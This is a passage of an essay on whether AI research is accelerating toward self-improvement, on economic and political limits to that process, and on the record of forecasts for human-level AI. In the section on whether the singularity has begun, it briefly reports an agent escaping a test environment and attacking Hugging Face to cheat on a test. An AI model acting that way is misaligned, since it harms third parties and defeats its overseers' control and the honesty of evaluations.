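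The estimate is therefore no firmer than the 80%. It still surprised people who already expected fast progress. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The estimate was the largest single reason Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027.

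In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive individual researchers must have become for overall progress to double. Part of that progress comes from bigger training runs, which AI hasn't sped up. If they used to supply half of it, software must now be improving three times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of three, or ninefold. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the figure to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find as research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

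For people to work ten times as fast, AI has to save them 90% of their time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that agents working without help finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs its researchers gave them from their own work. Anthropic's internal models may be much better, and people can save time on a job that AI only half finishes. But the gap is a reason to suspect that part of the acceleration has another source.

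Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes that much of the acceleration came from growth in the computing used for research. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training didn't explain the acceleration, but that conclusion doesn't cover the chips that run experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to buy more of those chips, so that it can test the extra ideas without delay. Counting the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. By the exponents in Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experimental computing grew in step, labour would account for only 55% of their joint effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

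The acceleration is still real, but this objection changes what we can infer from it about the loop. A loop that needs more chips at every turn can't go faster than people can pay for them and factories can make them.

### Why Erdil doubts an explosion

Erdil, who helped produce Epoch's estimates of r, has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents. He expects AI to transform the economy, but by a broader route than machines improving themselves. In 2025, he, Besiroglu and other colleagues argued that progress comes from many inputs growing together, including chips, data and practical experience, and that multiplying one of them soon leaves the others in short supply. In a joint interview, he and Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to describing the Industrial Revolution as a "horsepower explosion". Engines were essential, but so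 were changes in farming, transport, trade and finance.

Erdil also thinks past advances owe more to growth in computing than to clever reasoning about algorithms. AI companies have added researchers and chips at the same time, so people can easily credit the researchers with what the chips made possible. He also expects full automation to need abilities that current systems lack, which developers may be able to build only by using AI widely and learning from its failures.

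METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year, which counts against the version of this argument in which bottlenecks take effect soon. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. A lack of bottlenecks at a twofold speed-up is also weak evidence that there would be none at a hundredfold one, because waiting for experiments would then take up a much larger share of the time. Erdil has moved some way towards the other side. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate in which he gave an intelligence explosion before 2029 a chance of about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave it more than 50%.

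### How to tell whether the threshold has been crossed

Some people define the threshold as a particular speed of progress. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 in effective compute, which combines the size of training runs with software efficiency. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave it 8%. Anthropic's safety policy sets a lower threshold. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's work on research must plausibly be the cause. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met this threshold. Anthropic told investors in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that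 models from July had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

These are sensible triggers for precautions, but fast progress isn't necessarily self-sustaining. AI tools could double the pace of research once without speeding it up further, as better microscopes might do for biology. In the model, the sign of an explosion is that each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last while the number of chips and people stays the same. If the doubling time fell from eight months to four and then stayed at four, AI would have made research faster without crossing the threshold. A fall from eight months to 5.7, then 4, then 2.8 would be much stronger evidence that AI had crossed it.

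To look for this, a company would have to track the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and separate out the effect of its growing stock of chips. It could also run an experiment in which similar research teams get the same computing budget, some use the newest model and others use last year's, and the company compares how much each team improves the efficiency of training. If each new model sped the teams up by more than the added difficulty of the next improvement slowed them down, r would be above 1 in the sense that matters. The performance target would need to include long, poorly defined tasks as well as tests that a computer can mark, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's single comparison of one year with the period before it can't show whether the doubling time is still shrinking.

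## Third hurdle: whether the effects on society slow the process

Machines that can do research still depend on people to pay for their chips, build their power supply and put their work to use. People could directly postpone human-level machines by refusing to fund AI or by banning it. They could also delay the effects of AI by taking a long time to use it. Slow adoption would not directly postpone the machines themselves, although sceptics often cite it as a reason to doubt that they are near.

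### Why people take up technology slowly

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't remove the later delays.

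Narayanan gives the electrification of factories as one example in his slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories gained little from them for about forty years. Owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

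Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI progress is about to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they would expect its effects on society to be slow even if AI kept improving quickly, because many of the limits lie outside the technology itself. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it. For the same reason, they doubted that self-improvement would change much. Narayanan has since qualified this view in a conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), saying that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and giving self-improvement as an example. He still thinks that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work. But this is a large qualification, because people who expect a singularity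 are predicting such a discontinuity.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread and the speed limits. There is good reason to doubt the comparison with electric motors, because a company can hire a capable person without redesigning its building. If a machine could do the whole of a remote employee's job, the company could take it on in much the same way. The machine could also help with the reorganising.

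A human-level machine intelligence would still have to wait for people. A new drug needs clinical trials, which take years no matter who designed it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use this example but criticise people who treat it as the end of the discussion. They ask whether drug testing could become faster too.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q, used prices to examine the question in *Singularity draft review* (2005), a response to Kurzweil's book. He noted that the book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. A reader replied that publishing contracts rather than technology had caused the delay, which is the kind of limit Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

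Quiggin asked what people do when computing gets cheaper. The elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly they respond. If the price halves, the amount they buy rises by a factor of 2^e, so their total spending changes by a factor of:

2^e ÷ 2 = 2^(e − 1)

If e is 1.5, spending rises by 41% with each halving. Computing takes over more and more of the economy, and the parts it takes over start to grow at its pace. Quiggin gave the example of communications, where technical progress jumped from 4% or 5% a year to about 70% once signals became digital. If e is 0.5, spending falls by 29% with each halving. Computing becomes almost free, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Growth stays at its usual 3% or so only if e is very close to 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. He thought the true value was a bit above 1.

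When prices fall slowly, a value of e slightly above or below 1 takes a long time to change spending much. If e is 1.1, spending doubles after ten halvings of the price, which would have taken twenty years at the pace of 2005. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given AI performance falls 13-fold a year, which amounts to ten halvings in less than three years, so a small difference in e now matters much sooner.

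Quiggin reissued the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle that puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power". The comparison is a jibe, since his argument is about demand and doesn't predict when AI will reach any level of ability. In a new preface to *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), written in November, he said that either superintelligent agents might take over the economy, or AI might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. In the second case, he expects investors to lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He considers that case a bit more plausible at present and links to a chart that shows spending on AI flattening.

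Other figures suggest strong demand. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. If a 13-fold fall in price were the only cause of that twelvefold rise, e would be about 2, but Anthropic's models also improved and the company may have won customers from its rivals. Its quarter-over-quarter growth also slowed, from 144% to 47%.

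Another reason some people expect demand to run out is that workers who lose their jobs can't buy anything. *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand* (cousin_it, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that companies run by AI could buy energy and goods from one another and grow without human customers. That is possible in principle, but it assumes machines that can already run whole companies, so it has little bearing on the years before they can.

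### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Bottlenecks limit ordinary work just as they limit AI research. A reader who commented on the first version of Quiggin's argument, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), wrote that "speeding up the easy parts doesn't really get you very far." If AI makes 90 hours of a 100-hour project instant, but the other 10, perhaps for site visits and meetings, take as long as before, people can complete at most ten times as many projects. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's Law.

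Even the tenfold gain assumes that workers can switch jobs. If 100 people divide the project in the same proportions, 10 of them do the part that AI can't. Moving the other 90 to that part multiplies output by ten. If only 9 of the 90 can learn that work, 19 people do it and output rises by 90%. If none can, output doesn't rise.

But a tenfold increase would still be enormous. Output would grow by 4.7% a year if it took 50 years, and by 12% a year if it took 20, which is faster than China's average during its boom. The bottleneck may also shrink. If AI learned to do 99% of the work instead of 90%, the limit would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold.

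### Models in which growth explodes

In an ordinary economy, building more machines brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are only so many people to operate them. If AI could do all the work, companies could add workers as fast as they added machines, and growth would depend on how much they reinvested:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

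Suppose companies reinvest 25% of output, each dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, and 10% of the machines wear out each year. The economy then grows 15% a year. If AI research makes each dollar of machines twice as productive, growth rises to 40%. Further research would raise it more.

Economists often call growth explosive if it reaches 30% a year. At that rate the world economy would double every 2.6 years, compared with about every 23 years at 3%. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and considered most of them unlikely to be decisive. But they thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or how much physical bottlenecks would limit growth.

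Models that keep people essential to some tasks give much lower figures. In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a model to the history of automation in the United States. Growth accelerates in their model, but it is limited by the tasks that people still do, so output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

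Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 2024 is lower again. He took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14%:

4.6% × 14% ≈ 0.7%

That is the total productivity gain over the decade. His inputs came from studies of early language models, so the figure is probably too low for today's systems.

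These models disagree mainly about whether anything essential will remain for people to do. By the strictest definition, a human-level machine can do every intellectual task, which would leave only physical work, work that the law requires a person to do, and jobs where customers want a person. Those could still be serious bottlenecks, but robots and changes in the law could remove many of them. The history of automation is of little use for forecasting the effects of such a machine, because no past machine could do everything its operators did.

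### What the figures show so far

People have taken up AI quickly but don't use it for much of their work. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports a survey in which almost 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes figures they relied on, which show that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it made those hours 25% more productive, the gain for the whole economy was about 0.1% to 0.9%.

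Altman now thinks that habits are slowing things down. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he expected AI to upend the software industry quickly. In an August 2026 interview, covered in Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) ("Sam Altman's latest interview"), he said he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, including himself, since he still copied and pasted text and kept to-do lists instead of giving the work to his own company's agent.

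In February 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the previous decade's average. He saw this as a sign that AI was starting to raise productivity. A single year of faster growth is weak evidence, though, and statisticians often revise productivity figures.

Studies of AI's effect on jobs have produced different results. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. The two results are compatible if employers mostly respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, but higher interest rates and a weaker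 market for programmers may explain some of the American decline.

Radiology suggests that job losses can't be predicted from what AI can do alone. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016.

### Voters, electricity and Congress

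AI's effects don't have to be large to provoke opposition. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry lost nearly all of the 41 measures CNBC counted in ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) describes complaints about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The votes will stop or hinder projects in those places, but developers can build elsewhere, and the month-old results are too recent to have delayed any AI model.

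Power grids have probably slowed data centre construction more than voters have. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). Developers have planned far more data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland than the grids there can supply, and won't build them all. They also face shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. But doubling in five years means electricity use will grow about 15% a year, and more efficient chips will do more computation with each unit of electricity.

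Congress has discussed stronger measures but hasn't passed them, and they have not slowed AI so far. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced development. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar's priorities for the next Congress now include a narrower ban on machines that improve AI. The Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), this makes strong legislation much more likely, though President Trump would have to sign it.

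### Companies that ask to be slowed down

Some of the pressure to slow down comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, and the letter wasn't binding.

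Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The proposal, which has not become law, would require companies to assess risks and admit outside evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that protects the companies already in the lead.

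The waiting period would have little effect at first. If a new generation of models takes a year, a 90-day wait adds at most a quarter to that time. But if self-improving machines cut the time to three months, the same wait would double it. No generation could take less time than the wait, so an endless series of ever shorter steps couldn't fit into a few months or years. A company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements instead of one large one, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on how the law defined "much stronger".

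In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and models need a review before staff can use them. Altman had said that safety rather than business pressure must set the pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and outside testers were trying GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

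An antitrust suit could make joint slowdowns harder. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Such cases usually take years, and until a court or the government clarifies the law, companies have a reason not to agree on a pause, even if they all want one.

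### Money and rivals

Companies also have strong reasons to keep developing AI. Anthropic's November filing listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company can meet them only if it grows a lot or raises more money. A long pause would make both harder. If one company paused alone, its customers could move to a competitor.

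Governments have a similar worry about other countries, as Chalmers found at West Point. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest in the world. A gap of that size suggests that the United States could pause for a few months without losing its lead. A pause of several years would be riskier without an agreement that included China.

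But the same need for money makes AI companies vulnerable. If customers adopt AI too slowly to pay for the data centres, investors may stop funding new ones, as Quiggin expects. Researchers would then have fewer chips. This is the main way the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe could postpone both human-level machines and their effects.

### Whether the singularity has already begun

If a singularity means change too fast for people to foresee or direct, we should look for it in society. Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on Ti Morse's podcast Relentless, in the episode *Sam Altman*, released on 25 July (Morse, 2026). He had already written in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "the takeoff has started", though he admitted that people still died of disease and that robots weren't yet walking the streets.

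The week before the podcast, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Elon Musk replied to a post about this and other advances by writing that we are in the singularity. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the analyst Brian Jackson disagrees because the agent was still pursuing a task people had set, couldn't sustain itself, and stopped when OpenAI shut it down.

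Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney also rejected the claim, in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). The university's summary, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), gives two reasons, that AI can't yet learn while in use and that it can't yet make itself smarter. The first is largely right about models whose weights stay fixed after release. The second is now too strong, because AI has helped make its successors more efficient and has probably sped up research at Anthropic. But nobody has shown that this process sustains itself.

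The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test that doesn't depend on how AI works. He reasoned in 2015 that machines would replace more and more labour in the years before a singularity, so productivity growth should keep rising. According to *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (C C, 2018), he found that productivity had been weak for a long time and that unemployment had not risen systematically. Brynjolfsson's figure of 2.7% productivity growth for 2025 would be an improvement, but American productivity grew about as fast on average between the late 1940s and the early 1970s.

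Everyday life looks ordinary too. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), on the blog How to Think About Technology, the historian Lee Vinsel writes that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

A singularity that began inside a few laboratories would be slow to show up in economic data, so the data can't rule out an early stage of one. Mathematicians have seen AI settle more famous problems in six months than people had in decades, and few of them predicted it. But most people can still foresee roughly what their work and their town will be like next year. The singularity has not begun by any definition that requires society as a whole to change abruptly.

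In July, Altman described the singularity as under way, but on a podcast released on 6 December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Tom Sanders (2026) reports in Newsweek's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. This inconsistency makes the word a poor description of the state of AI. Altman also wasn't confident that fully self-improving AI would turn out well, and called for "limits about how fast and how far that is allowed to go".

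### How long society could delay the machines

The possible delay can be put into rough numbers. Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. Ho and colleagues' estimate of efficiency gains adds a further 2.8-fold a year, so together they multiply effective computing about 13-fold. Suppose that voters, grids or investors stopped all growth in computing but research continued. The remaining pace, as a share of the old one, would be:

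log(2.8) ÷ log(13) ≈ 40%

An advance that was two years away would then be five years away. The delay would be longer if researchers needed more chips to keep finding better methods, and shorter if AI made them much more productive. An effective worldwide ban on training more capable models could delay the advance for as long as governments enforced the ban.

Nothing of that size has happened. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, the local votes moved some building sites, and the bills in Congress haven't passed. Society is therefore much more likely to slow the consequences of human-level machines than to delay the machines themselves. The exception is any definition of human-level intelligence that requires employers to use the machines, such as the full automation of labour, because any delay in adoption then delays the date when the definition is met.

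## When human-level machines have been expected, and how the forecasts fared

Predicted dates for human-level machines range from 1985 to several centuries from now. Some of the spread comes from definitions, since a forecaster who requires the machine to have hands will name a later year than one who requires only good conversation. Much of the rest comes from how people arrive at their dates.

### Personal judgement

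The earliest forecasters looked at the state of the field and guessed how much was left to do. Turing expected machines to do fairly well in a five-minute conversation by about 2000. But in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. In 1965, I. J. Good thought that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

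In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. *Overly Optimistic AI Claims*, a page of course notes, quotes the theorem forecast and two broader ones. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Marvin Minsky expected in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Early programs had done well on logic and board games, but this was a poor guide to how programs would do on other tasks.

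Vinge chose a wide window. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Sceptics' forecasts have mostly been guesses too. The roboticist Alan Winfield gave 2135 as the earliest date, and Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, expected to wait centuries. When IEEE Spectrum asked experts in 2017, Brooks said that machines as intelligent and as conscious as people were well over 100 years away. Marcus thought it could take 20 to 50 years for machines to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people do. Walsh doubts that there will be a singularity, but he named his 2018 book *2062* after the date for human-level machines that he got from surveying about 300 experts.

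The economist Robin Hanson showed his working. He asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years, as a share of the distance to human level. They typically answered 5% to 10%, so at a constant pace the whole distance takes:

20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years, or 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years

This matches the two to four centuries he gave IEEE Spectrum, though he expected it to take about a century if engineers manage to emulate a brain. The calculation assumes that the pace stays constant and that researchers can tell how far away the goal is. Neural networks covered much of the remaining distance in speech recognition and translation within a few years.

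### Extrapolating hardware

A forecast based on hardware needs three numbers: the speed of a brain, the speed of a present-day computer, and the time computers take to double in speed.

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(speed needed ÷ speed now)

In 1998, Moravec estimated that a brain's work took 10¹⁴ operations per second, while a good desktop computer did about 10⁹. Closing that gap takes 16.6 doublings, which at 18 months each would take 25 years, until 2023. This fits Moravec's prediction that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. He expected robots to take longer to reach human intellect, until about 2040. The same year, Bostrom argued for expecting superintelligence by 2033, though he later added that he gave this less than a 50% chance.

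Kurzweil expects machines to match people by 2029, assuming that brain research will have supplied the software. His date of 2045 for the singularity comes from a different calculation. By the mid-2040s, he reckoned, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. If people then spend $10¹² a year on computers, the machines they buy in one year will do:

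10²⁶ × (10¹² ÷ 10³) = 10³⁵ calculations per second

That is a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which Kurzweil considered enough to transform human life. But there is no obvious reason to choose a billion. His forecasts imply that computing per dollar grows tenfold about every 2.2 years, so if a million times were enough, the singularity would come around 2038.

All these dates are for a precondition, and the software does not have to arrive on the same schedule.

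### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra asked when somebody would be able to afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The model works as follows:

1. Estimate the computation needed to train such a model with the methods of 2020. Cotra used six reference points, or "anchors". The lowest is a human upbringing, at about 10²⁴ FLOP. The highest is evolution. If all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment did 10²⁵ FLOP/s between them for a billion years, the total is on the order of 10⁴¹. Another anchor is based on the size of the genome, and the other three assume a neural network of roughly brain size.
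2. Give each anchor a weight. Cotra gave 5% to the upbringing, 65% to the three networks, 10% to the genome and 10% to evolution. The last 10% covered the possibility that none of these would be enough. The median requirement came out at roughly 10³⁵ FLOP.
3. Reduce the requirement as methods improve. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years, up to a limit.
4. Estimate what a dollar buys. In 2020 it bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Cotra assumed that this would double every 2.5 years.
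5. Estimate the largest sum anyone will spend on one training run. Cotra assumed $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of a large country.
6. Find the year in which the affordable computation overtakes the required computation.

The median answer was about 2052.

The three network anchors differ in how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and needs 10¹⁵ practice attempts would take 10³¹ FLOP to train if each attempt lasts a second, and 3.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP if each lasts an hour.

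Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, objected in 2021 that the computation used by brains or by evolution is a poor guide to what a different design would need. The anchors span 17 powers of ten, so the forecast date depends heavily on the weight given to each, which is a matter of personal judgement.

The parts of the model that people can check did better than this criticism might suggest, with one exception. For 2025, steps 4 and 5 give:

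$10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released that year. The exception is the improvement in methods. Over six years, the requirement falls about fivefold if it halves every 2.5 years, but 512-fold if it halves every eight months, the rate Ho and colleagues measured for language models.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because an AI that could automate research might be transformative by itself and might be trainable on short tasks. In a 2023 discussion, she gave a median of about 2036 for AI that can do 99% of fully remote jobs. In 2026, she again admitted that she had underestimated AI.

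### Asking the researchers

AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) draws on a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. Another 738 took part in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers replied in 2023, after the organisers extended the invitation from two venues to six.

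In these surveys, high-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys.

Other respondents got a question about full automation of labour, meaning that for every occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for the two questions is strange, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Both questions included an instruction to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption, but some people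 may have read the jobs question as being about adoption. People who got that question had just estimated when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Half of the respondents named the year in which they would give a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, while the other half gave the chance for certain years. In 2023, the first group put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the published figure weights them equally.

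Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the questions about tasks and jobs and used the median expert instead of an average. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. But the experts disagreed widely. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter a chance above 60%.

Taking an average also gives some opinions more weight than others. In one of Adamczewski's examples, two experts give chances of 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the more sceptical expert says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, even though that expert now thinks the event is ten times less likely. Taking the geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. But that method gives very confident forecasts a lot of weight, which may be unwise when people are guessing about the next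 century.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming this happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047 to the same question. Including the experts' 20% chance that it won't happen this century moves their 50% point to roughly 2057.

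### Extending a trend

METR's time horizons offer a shorter route to a date. When METR published the measure in March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had been doubling every seven months. A working month is about 167 hours, so:

log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings
7.4 × 7 months ≈ 52 months

This gives mid-2029, and METR gave a range from late 2028 to early 2031. By November 2026 the horizon had reached about 40 hours, a working week, and was doubling every 3.6 months. On that trend, it would reach month-long tasks after two more doublings, in mid-2027.

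For a year-long project of about 2,000 hours, the result of the same calculation depends heavily on the inputs. OpenAI's researchers found that agents had a horizon of only two or three hours on the work the researchers actually gave them, so the table also includes that starting point.

| Horizon in late 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks) | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
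| 2.5 hours (OpenAI researchers' own work) | late 2029 | mid-2032 |

These dates are for a 50% chance of success, mostly on software tasks. Nobody has shown what horizon would count as human level, or that the trend will continue that far.

The AI Futures Project used the horizons as one input to a larger model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original version used them to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need. This is an AI whose maker would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model then adds the effect of AI on AI research, which makes its curves bend upwards.

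The group has revised its dates often. *AI 2027*, its scenario of April 2025, had AI taking over research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the takeover between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the 65% figure to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

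### Where opinion stood in late 2026

The group's November update forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues all expect it in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

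Several forecasting methods give fairly similar dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, gives February 2027. These methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. If METR overestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, several of the dates are too early.

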